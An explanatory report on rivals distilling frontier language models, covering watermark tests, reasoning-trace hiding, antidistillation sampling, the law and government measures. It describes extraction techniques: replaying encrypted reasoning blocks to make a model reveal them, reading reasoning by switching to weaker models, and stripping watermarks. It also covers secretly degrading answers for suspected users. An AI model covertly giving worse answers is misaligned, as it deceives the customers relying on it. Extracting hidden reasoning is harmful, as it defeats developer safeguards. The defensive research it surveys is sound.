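A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A reader does not notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green, a text of *n* tokens without a watermark should contain about *γn* green tokens. When the actual count is *g*, the number of standard deviations above chance is:

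*z* = (*g* − *γn*) / √(*nγ*(1 − *γ*))

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a student can inherit a trace of this pattern. With access to the suspect model's weights, the paper's test detected training on watermarked answers even when they made up only 5% of the fine-tuning text. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The test counted each token only once in the same context, because repeated phrases would make weak evidence look strong.

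The test can detect a very faint trace if the sample is large enough. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and 26% of 100,000 tokens from a student are green. The expected count is 25,000 and the standard deviation is about 137, so the extra 1,000 tokens give a *z* of 7.3. The probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in a trillion. The companies accused of distillation release many of their models with open weights, which suits this kind of test.

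Watermarks have a better-understood error rate than stylistic fingerprints because the developer chooses the key at random, so a model that was not trained on watermarked text should favor the key's green tokens only by chance. But detecting a watermark does not show how the student model got the text. If a developer watermarked all its answers, customers would post some of them online, and a company that trained on those pages could have its model test positive without opening an account. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot with SynthID since 2024, so watermarked text is probably already on the web.

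Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a distiller who expects a watermark can remove its trace and keep most of what the student learned, so the absence of a trace is only weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to leave a stronger trace with less harm to the answers. The method uses a stand-in student model to predict which word choices will be easiest to detect after training, and favours those.

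If Anthropic announced that it had found its watermark in a Chinese model, outsiders would again have to trust the company, because it holds the key to the test. Publishing the key would help the next distiller, but an independent laboratory could receive it in advance and run the test itself. An API provider could also use a separate key for each pool of accounts it suspects. Answers sent only to one pool are much less likely to be common on the web, so finding that pool's pattern in a model would be strong evidence that the model's developer had trained on those answers. The developer might still have bought them from a reseller as old conversation logs, without sending any requests.

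## Making answers less useful for training a rival

A developer often identifies a copying campaign only after the copier has saved many answers. Some defences therefore change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. All of these defences have some drawback for honest customers, and researchers have tested them mostly on small models and mathematics problems.

### Hiding the reasoning

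The most common defence is to withhold the reasoning trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave customers its full trace, but Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Extended thinking* says customers who want Claude 4's full traces have to ask their account team. OpenAI also provides only summaries for its o-series models. Anthropic can leave the trace field empty, and it charges the same for the reasoning whether or not the customer can read it.

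Customers who can't see a model's full reasoning lose a way to check its work. A programmer may want to know why an assistant deleted the wrong file, and a student may learn more from the steps than from the result. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) object to summaries for this reason.

Summaries also protect less than they seem to. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak open model to expand summaries and final answers into longer, approximate reasoning traces, then trained a student on these traces and afterwards applied reinforcement learning. They first used an open teacher so that they could compare the rebuilt traces with the real ones. The student trained on rebuilt traces did worse at first than one trained on real traces, but after reinforcement learning the gap on the harder mathematics tests essentially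 disappeared. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

The student models in these tests had about 3 billion weights, and the result may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. Summaries still make extra work for the copier and reduce the risk that a trace reveals a password or API key the model has memorized.

Ding and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps the trace readable. Their method removes the model's remarks to itself and reorders intermediate conclusions, which hinders a human reader much less than it hinders the training of a student model. A student with 32 billion weights scored 46.88% on the 2024 AIME after training on the altered traces, compared with 54.17% after training on the originals. The loss is about two problems in 30, so the copier still gets most of the benefit.

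### Tying the reasoning to one conversation

Encryption doesn't fully hide a trace, because the model has to read the encrypted blocks that the customer's software sends back. In the cases against Moonshot and DeepSeek, copiers allegedly put a block into a different conversation and had the model write it out. In response, Anthropic's API now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, according to the company's help page *Preserved thinking*. If any of these have changed, the API rejects the request unless the customer has set it to discard the affected reasoning and continue.

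The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there, but distillers can still avoid the rule on those four models by using older accounts.

Many honest programs edit earlier turns too. The developer guide, also called Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, lists the habits that now cause trouble and what to do instead:

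| What the customer's software does | Why | Anthropic's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes old turns but keeps recent ones word for word | To keep a long session within the model's length limit | Let Anthropic's servers summarize, or restart from the summary alone |
| Adds a reminder and deletes it on the next turn | To stop reminders piling up | A reminder that expires by itself |
| Rewrites the opening instructions on each request | To update the time or the remaining budget | A new instruction later in the conversation |
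| Changes the list of tools during a session | To unlock a tool after a login, for example | A message that adds or withdraws the tool |
| Reloads a changing image from a fixed address | To show the latest screenshot | A stored copy of each image |

Software that only adds messages to the end of a conversation keeps working, and so do Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code. The burden therefore falls on outside companies that build their own coding assistants and other agents, some of which compete with Claude Code. Several of the alternatives are still in beta. If a company discards the reasoning instead of changing its software, the model loses access to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can use significantly more output tokens, which the customer pays for.

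Anthropic also restricts moving a session from a stronger model to a weaker one with weaker safeguards. Outside researchers had done this to read the stronger model's encrypted reasoning. When a session moves to a model that isn't allowed to read the earlier reasoning, the API drops that reasoning. This affects routers, which pick a model for each request to save money, and software that switches to a backup model when the first is unavailable. The conversation continues, but the new model has to redo the earlier reasoning.

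On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a banned copier can't simply resume saved sessions from a new account. Switching between unlinked accounts during a Claude Code session also makes the next response slower and more expensive.

Anthropic's help page gives no figure for how much these rules reduce copying. The rules should work well against the trick they target. But if Javaheri and colleagues' results hold for larger models, a copier who loses access to the exact traces can rebuild nearly equivalent ones from any summaries Anthropic still provides.

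### Choosing words that teach badly

A developer can also leave the trace visible but change its wording. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) proposes a way to choose words that still make sense to a reader but make a student model trained on them worse.

The developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It calculates which small change to the stand-in's weights would most increase its error on a set of problems, then saves a second copy with that change. For each possible next token *x*, it compares the two copies:

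*d*(*x*) = [ln *p*worse(*x*) − ln *p*stand-in(*x*)] / *ε*

Here *ε* is the size of the change. If *d*(*x*) is positive, the damaged copy favours *x* more than the original does. The same number also estimates how much training on *x* would damage the stand-in, because both effects depend on the same product of two gradients:

*d*(*x*) ≈ ∇(error on the problems) · ∇ ln *p*stand-in(*x*)

This symmetry makes the method affordable. The developer runs two small models once per token instead of simulating a training step for every word in the vocabulary. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to:

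exp( ln *p*teacher(*x*) / *T* + *λ* · *d*(*x*) )

*T* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose *T* is 1 and the teacher would normally choose between two equally good continuations with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If *λd* is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the second becomes more likely, at about 60%. A nonsensical word with a probability of one in 100,000 would remain very rare at that strength, but with a large enough *λ* such words would appear in the output.

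Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights, and a Qwen stand-in and a Llama student with about 3 billion each. The teacher was still 70% accurate when its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Doing the same damage just by raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

Accuracy doesn't fully measure how much worse the answers become for readers. In one published sample, from a setting where the teacher was right about 71% of the time, the model begins its trace by repeating the word "fiber" and refusing to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. Few customers would pay for a response like this, even with the right answer at the end. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism and argues that tests should also measure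 whether the traces are fluent and usable.

The original test also assumed a careless copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated the test with the same three models and a slightly more careful copier. At settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy, the defence had reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Deleting repetitive passages from the traces restored much of the student's lost accuracy. When the copier could also ask again after wrong answers, using twice as many requests in total, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. A developer can't easily forbid these retries, because honest customers who get wrong answers have to ask again too.

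Some developers' APIs let customers supply the first words of the model's answer. Supplying a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points, and with enough requests the defence then had almost no effect at any of these settings. Anthropic has removed this feature from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, but DeepSeek still offers it.

Javaheri and colleagues found another weakness by giving the student reinforcement learning after distillation, as a serious competitor would. They tested three strengths of the defence, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained under the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student trained on clean traces, and better than one that had received reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it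 left the teacher nearly useless. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even the 10% loss.

Newer papers report stronger effects. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the teacher's finished traces. It reports that students scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, which is close to random guessing. But Libon and colleagues include this method among the defences that researchers have tested only against careless copiers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that changes only the few passages that matter most and is designed to keep the trace coherent, which makes it harder for a copier to notice the change and discard the data.

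### Giving suspects worse answers in secret

These defences affect honest customers as well as copiers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended changing answers subtly and only for suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's summary, a provider can vary its answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send a suspect's requests to a less capable model without saying so. The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs and can make them less accurate.

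Banned operators open new accounts, as Anthropic says happened in the Alibaba campaign. Secretly making answers less useful for training avoids this, because an operator who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor training data.

It is hard to say how much a copier would lose. The experiment by Ding and colleagues is probably the closest to changing the route and style, and it lowered the student's score by about seven points. A weaker model's answers might hurt a small student very little, since small students sometimes learn better from smaller teachers. They would hurt a company training a flagship model more, because the company wants help with problems its model can't already solve.

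According to the advisory, the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A company collecting training data can check the answers it receives by mixing in questions it already knows the answers to, or by running code against tests. Ordinary customers often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may be easier to deceive than the copiers.

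The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises the main objection, that a customer suspected by mistake gets worse answers with no way to find out. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that would happen to about 1,000 customers in a million. They would pay full price, and some would act on the answers, for example by releasing code after a shallower security review than they had paid for. A banned customer can appeal or go to a competitor, but these customers would not know they had a reason to do either.

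The agencies advise warning safety researchers and outside evaluators, which addresses part of this problem, and some of their suggestions would leave the answer correct. Neither precaution helps an ordinary business whose requests go to a weaker model. The Next Web reports no reply from the agencies or the American developers to the objection.

Anthropic may already have made milder undisclosed changes. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked Claude Code source code, according to which the API silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to the instructions in Claude Code sessions. A rival that trained on recordings of those sessions might teach its model to call tools that don't exist. This harms honest customers less than a weaker model would, provided that Claude itself ignores the fake tools.

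### What customers and copiers both need

Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence that works on single answers to fail, because an answer that is useful to an ordinary customer is also useful for training a rival. In their example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a company that wants to train a model to write proofs, so removing steps hurts both. Code that runs and accurate translations are similarly useful to both kinds of customer. Competition also limits how far a developer can go, because most people would choose a better model over a better protected one.

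Reasoning traces are a partial exception, because they are often more useful to a copier than to a customer. In the grade-school mathematics experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the student model learned far more from traces than from answers alone. A customer who only wants the answer loses little without the trace. Hiding traces is therefore a better trade-off for the developer than making the answers worse.

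Hiding a model's reasoning trace gives less protection for the work that copiers have reportedly wanted most. In a coding session, the commands and finished code stay visible and show much of the method. Long written answers often contain their own reasoning. As long as customers want summaries of the hidden reasoning, developers will reveal enough for a copier to rebuild a rough version of it.

In a narrow field, developers can instead refuse requests openly, as Claude Fable 5 does with many cybersecurity requests. Security professionals lose a useful tool, but they know when they are being refused. If Anthropic's account of Zhipu (Z.AI) is right, the refusals protected Fable's answers, but Zhipu responded by collecting answers from other models.

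### The delay of GLM-5.5

The best public evidence that defences slow a competitor is Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (26 November 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month and had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

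This person also said that Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that new American limits on overseas computing could delay it until early 2027 or later. The limits took effect on 19 November, a week before the report. By this account, the safeguards partly explain the earlier delay, and the limits could prolong it. An outsider can't fully separate the two effects, because a company that expects to lose computing power may change its plans before a rule takes effect.

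The model's size could also explain a delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and "partly" is consistent with ordinary engineering problems. GLM-5.5 was at most a few weeks late when Reuters published its report.

In December, VOA repeated Reuters' account without confirming it independently, but added two analysts' views relevant to the cause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected defences against distillation to affect post-training for intermediate releases first, and computing limits to matter more for the pretraining of flagship models. If he is right, the defences should have delayed GLM-5.4 more than GLM-5.5. Yet Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size. This counts against the source's explanation, though a flagship needs post-training too,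 and GLM-5.4 might have come out earlier or been better with more of Claude's answers.

Paul Triolo, a consultant, pointed out that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that Z.AI has been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. The computing rule may therefore explain less of Z.AI's delay than it would of a delay at Moonshot, which makes the safeguards a slightly more plausible cause.

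Reuters also reported, again citing one unnamed person, that safeguards had slowed Moonshot. The person said Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as answers from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to collect. Neither company immediately commented. If the account is accurate, the stronger defences at Anthropic and OpenAI protected those two companies and made distillation harder for Moonshot, but it could still use their competitors' answers.

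## Whether the law forbids it and whether developers can fairly object

Technical defences make copying slower and more expensive but do not stop it, so a developer may also want to sue. American law offers four main theories: breach of contract, copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets, and unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. Tiwari, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, finds gaps in all four and concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal".

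No frontier developer appears to have sued over distillation. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction over their terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it made its February accusations. Tiwari's article, written after the agencies' September advisory, mentions no lawsuits either. Lawyers therefore must argue from other cases, mostly about scraping (the automated copying of websites).

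Under most of these theories, how a distiller got the answers matters more than what it did with them, as Variant's *License to Distill* argues. Variant is not neutral, since it is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on a few companies' control of AI. The table gives a developer's rough chances against three kinds of distiller.

| Theory | Customer using its own name | Banned customer using false accounts | Buyer of saved answers |
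|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Good, if the court enforces the training ban | Better, because the customer also broke the rules on access | Usually no claim |
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Possible but untested | Possible if the buyer knew the seller had used improper means |
| CFAA | Weak | Good, if the developer can prove enough loss | Weak |

### Contract

To win a claim for breach of contract, a developer must show that the defendant agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. Agreement is usually easy to prove. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts enforce online terms if the site gives users reasonable notice, and Anthropic makes users accept its terms when they create an account. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers without permission breaks those terms, but a court may still decline to enforce them.

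The main obstacle is preemption. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, even when copyright doesn't protect the material. Courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to a copyright, which binds everyone.

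The appeals court in New York took a different approach in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website where music fans transcribe lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court rejected its contract claim because the claim was really about control over copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation, since an AI developer also tries to control how customers reuse text it probably does not own.

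California judge William Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold the data, which X's terms forbade, but the posts belonged to X's users. Alsup held that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position because they assign their rights in outputs to customers and then restrict how customers use those outputs.

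Alsup added that he was not concerned with contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. Variant also points out that the leading preemption victories involved free public websites, so a company that sells answers through a paid API has a better argument. The parties in *Bright Data* settled before any appeal, and other judges do not have to follow the ruling. A developer's chances may therefore depend on where it sues and whether its customer negotiated the contract or only clicked to accept it.

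A pending case may show how courts treat signed licences. Fastcase, a legal publisher, licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, then accused it of using the data to train and run a competing AI research service, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). Alexi says its use complied with the agreement. Fastcase has an easier case than OpenAI or Anthropic would have against a distiller, because it supplied an existing database under a licence that limited what Alexi could use it for.

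A ban on building competing models also raises an antitrust question. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with customers who promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that LinkedIn had offered API access on that condition. A distiller using this defence would probably have to show that the ban harms competition overall. Variant doubts that this would be easy to show against one developer among many.

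Damages are another problem. In *Bright Data*, X could not rely on losses from the copying, because copyright law preempted that part of its claim, and it did not adequately plead any loss from the access itself. A distiller who paid full price for every answer has arguably caused no loss through the access. The developer's real loss is the business that later goes to the distilled model, which is hard to measure and comes from the training rather than the access.

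A contract also binds only the parties to it. If a customer sells saved Claude conversations to a rival, Anthropic may have a claim against the seller, but the buyer promised Anthropic nothing. Variant thinks Anthropic could hold the buyer liable only by showing that the buyer and seller acted together.

Even a strong legal claim may be worth little against a company in China. Variant calls such a claim "a right without a remedy", because an American developer could win a judgment but could rarely enforce it there. Chinese officials also defend distillation itself.

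### Copyright

A model's answers probably have no copyright, so a developer can't rely on copyright law. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as Tiwari notes. Copyright would otherwise be the developer's most useful legal theory, because it binds everyone, including someone who buys the answers second-hand.

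*Thaler* concerned a picture that its owner said a machine had made by itself. A person who writes sufficiently creative prompts might still own part of the result, but in distillation that person is the distiller, not the developer. Some scholars argue that the people who build and train a machine can claim authorship of its output, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already assigned any such rights to their customers.

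A developer could instead claim copyright in the model's weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify, because an automated process sets the individual numbers and the numbers serve a function rather than express anything. The distiller also never copies the weights. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) similarly noted that someone who reconstructs a model from its answers may implement it differently, and that copyright protects software's code rather than its function.

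The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works. It probably doesn't cover the trick for decrypting hidden reasoning, because a model wrote that reasoning and it is likely not copyrighted.

European law may offer developers more protection. The EU has a separate database right that protects investment rather than creativity, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that it can protect the investment in a model. The United States has no equivalent. Even in Europe, the right would fit weight theft better than distillation, which copies only the model's answers.

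### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids acquiring the information by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. It allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, if the person got the product fairly. A closed model's weights probably qualify as a trade secret, but answers that a developer sells to the public do not.

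Developers' best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between companies that provide life insurance quotes. Compulife had a free website where anyone could request a quote. Its competitors hired a hacker, who used a bot to collect 43 million quotes, and they used the data to run their own service. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta accepted that single quotes were not secret but said the whole database could be. Proskauer (2020) explains that the court saw nothing improper in looking up quotes by hand, but thought large-scale automated collection could be "improper means". In 2024 the same court upheld a judgment against the competitors.

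A developer could argue that distillation is similar, because a script collects far more answers than a person could request by hand. However, Compulife's website was for people looking up individual quotes, whereas a developer sells API access so that software can send requests in bulk. According to Proskauer, the court also stressed in 2024 that the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work, and that scraping can be perfectly legitimate.

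The secret a distiller takes is also harder to identify. The 43 million quotes were pieces of an existing database. A language model does not store a set of answers, so the developer would have to argue that the answers stand in for the weights. Variant says no court has accepted this argument.

A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog argues that *Compulife* inverted the reasoning of *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an earlier case in which another appeals court narrowed liability under the CFAA for collecting public data. Courts outside the Atlanta court's region do not have to follow *Compulife*, and Proskauer warns that another court may decide that public data cannot support a trade secret claim.

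Hidden reasoning traces fit trade secret law better than ordinary answers do, because developers try to keep them secret. In a related pending case, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, the medical AI company OpenEvidence alleges that a competitor used false professional credentials to extract its system prompts, the hidden instructions for how its model should behave. If OpenEvidence wins, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a stronger argument against anyone who tricked their models into revealing hidden reasoning. A buyer can also be liable under trade secret law if it knew, or should have known, that the seller got the secret improperly.

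### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who misuses information they are allowed to access does not break this law. A distiller who signs up honestly, pays and uses a valid API key has authorized access, even if training on the outputs breaks the contract.

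The answer changes if the developer has banned the distiller. Courts in scraping cases have accepted that a user who loses access to a login-protected service and then returns, including through false accounts, may be acting without authorization. Anthropic's account of operators who moved to new accounts after a ban fits this theory well. It is less clear how a court would treat a Chinese company that gives a false location when it first signs up, because Anthropic's general policy excludes the company but Anthropic has not banned it individually.

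The developer must also prove at least $5,000 in "loss" to bring a civil claim. Some courts count only harm connected to the computer systems, so the value of the answers would not qualify. Others include the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defences, which for Anthropic or OpenAI would probably be well over $5,000.

Tricking a model with a prompt probably isn't hacking by itself. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to apply the CFAA to someone who gets a chatbot to answer a question it was supposed to refuse. Copying encrypted reasoning into another conversation looks more like defeating a technical barrier, but Henderson and Lemley wrote before either company reported that method.

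### The charge of double standards

Critics say that American developers are in no position to complain. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and received no answer before it published. The charge amounts to this argument:

1. American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission, and they call this fair use.
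2. Training a model on another model's answers is the same in every way that matters.
3. American developers therefore cannot object when others train on their models' answers.

Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission, depending on factors such as the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup, who also heard the X case, held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, according to Business Standard's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

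The first premise is therefore well supported, though courts are still deciding how far fair use extends. Anthropic has also argued in court that it could not license enough text to train Claude "at any price". On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the court hearing the New York Times' case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Eight days later, the agencies acted against Chinese distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington cannot consistently defend training on copyrighted text while opposing distillation.

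The second premise has some force too. Distillers and AI developers both copy text and use it to adjust a model's weights, usually without republishing it. Henderson and Lemley think training a new model on an old one's outputs looks like the kind of transformative use that AI companies defend when they train on other people's work. In some respects the distiller has the better case, because books are protected by copyright and a model's answers probably are not. Distillers also generally pay something for the answers, while Anthropic paid nothing for the pirated books when it downloaded them.

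Developers can reply that their customers agreed not to train rival models, while most authors had no contract with developers. This difference matters for customers who accepted the terms, but not for companies that bought old conversations. The lack of a contract also doesn't mean that an author gave permission, and some of the websites that developers scraped had their own terms.

Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic for scraping its site in breach of its user agreement. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which would have let it rely on defences such as fair use. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic has again argued that copyright law preempts Reddit's claims. According to Variant, nothing formally stops Anthropic from taking the opposite position if it sues a distiller, but its opponents would quote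 its arguments from the Reddit case against it.

Developers have a stronger complaint about deception. A company can object to false accounts and stolen credentials whatever it thinks about training data. *Bartz* supports this, because the judge treated the training separately from how Anthropic acquired the books. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers could be acceptable even if it was wrong to obtain them by fraud.

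Critics can answer that Anthropic also acquired material improperly. But Anthropic paid to settle that claim, and the same standard would require a company that got Claude's answers through fraud to pay as well. Sony and Warner, which sued Anthropic in August 2026 over song lyrics and sheet music, say the $1.5 billion settlement was too small to deter a company of its size, according to Reuters' *Sony, Warner Music sue Anthropic over songs used in AI training* (2026). Complaints about deception do not apply to an American rival that distills Claude under its own name.

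Developers can also point out that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while few people would use a chatbot as a substitute for a novel in its training data. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2025), a court rejected fair use for a company that copied legal summaries to train a rival research tool. The court ruled this way mainly because the company was building a market substitute, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). A developer could therefore defend training on novels and still object to training a competitor on its outputs. However, people wrote the summaries in *ROSS*, so the summaries had a much stronger claim to copyright than Claude's answers do. The ruling was also on appeal when Variant wrote.

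Some owners of training data say that AI replaces their work too. Sony and Warner allege that Claude generates lyrics that compete with their songs as "harmful market substitutes". The instructional website wikiHow accuses OpenAI of taking more than 11,000 articles. A chatbot that explains how to fix a leaking tap could replace one of those articles much more completely than it could replace a novel, so for this kind of material, ordinary training differs little from distillation.

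The last reply is that distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. This risk may justify restrictions, but it has no bearing on what developers are owed. The same concern applies to any equally capable open-weight model with weak safeguards, whether or not it was distilled, and it would not justify banning an American company from distilling Claude into a safe model. The government has also invoked national security both for and against restrictions, since the Justice Department warned that restricting training on copyrighted works would give foreign adversaries an advantage.

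Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. A developer that defends its own training and condemns distillation may be inconsistent, but this doesn't show which of its positions is wrong. An author can consistently object to both kinds of training. The charge of inconsistency weakens the broad claim that training on a model's outputs is theft, as Google suggested when it called distillation "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". It weakens complaints about fraud and broken promises much less.

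### Free-riding and cheaper models

Developers argue on economic grounds that distillation lets rivals benefit from research they didn't pay for and then charge less. If this happens quickly enough, the developer may not recover its investment and will have less reason to build the next model.

The length of the developer's lead matters a great deal. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $125 million a month for a year, after running costs, if nobody copied it. Once a cheaper copy appears, monthly earnings fall by half.

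| When the copy appears | Earnings over the year | Profit after development costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| After 8 months | $1.25 billion | $250 million |
| After 4 months | $1 billion | $0 |
| After 2 months | $875 million | –$125 million |

The effect could be much smaller, because distilled models may not match the models they were trained to imitate, and a competitor might have cut prices without copying anyone. Investors have not abandoned Anthropic so far, and the company is valued at $2 trillion, according to Sony and Warner's complaint. That does not show distillation is harmless, since investors may expect Anthropic to keep its lead or get better at preventing copying.

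American law does not protect an investment just because it was expensive. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to a telephone directory because it lacked originality. Trade secret law likewise lets competitors learn from a product they acquired fairly. These rules permit some free-riding because customers benefit from competition. Authors can also accuse AI developers of free-riding, since people may write fewer books if developers can train models on them without paying.

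Cheap open-weight models put pressure on prices, and researchers can study and change them without asking the original developer. Variant argues that without distillation, a few companies could end up controlling frontier AI, and Henderson and Lemley also warn against such concentration of power. Some of the benefits return to the United States. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5's outputs to train Inkling. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's outputs, part of Anthropic's investment would have helped another American company compete with Anthropic.

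These benefits depend partly on someone continuing to build stronger models. Weak legal protection may also lead developers to restrict access. Variant expects American developers to keep their newest models from the general public and sell them through negotiated business contracts, which are easier to enforce. Individual customers and small companies would then lose access even if they had never copied anything.

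Tiwari proposes a narrow federal rule against large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, compatibility testing and benchmarking. The rule would cover American distillers with valid accounts, whom the bills before Congress leave out. A court would still have to decide what a customer meant to do with the model's answers, which is often unclear from the requests alone.

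## What governments have done

American developers would struggle to enforce a court judgment in China, so the US government has relied on its control over exports, chips and payments. By early December 2026, officials had accused Chinese companies of distillation and threatened them with sanctions, but no sanctions for it had been publicly reported. The new measure with the most practical effect limits access to computing power rather than to American models' answers.

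| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Federal agencies | Help developers detect and resist distillation, consider penalties | In effect since April |
| H.R. 8283 | Federal agencies, and anyone who deals with companies they sanction | Identify and list foreign distillers, consider sanctions | Approved by a House committee, not enacted |
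| AI Cyber Defense Act | A federal standards agency | Write voluntary standards | Proposed in October |
| Overseas computing rule | Operators of certain data centres outside the US | Get a licence to serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Three chip bills | Mainly makers of chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter limits on sales to China | Cleared for the year-end defence bill, not enacted |

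### The April memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memorandum the first major US response to the developers' complaints.

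Besides making accusations, Kratsios used the memorandum to commit the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, helping those companies coordinate, and working out best practices with them. The memorandum does not penalize anyone for distilling a model. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes, Kratsios promised only to "explore a range of measures" against foreign actors.

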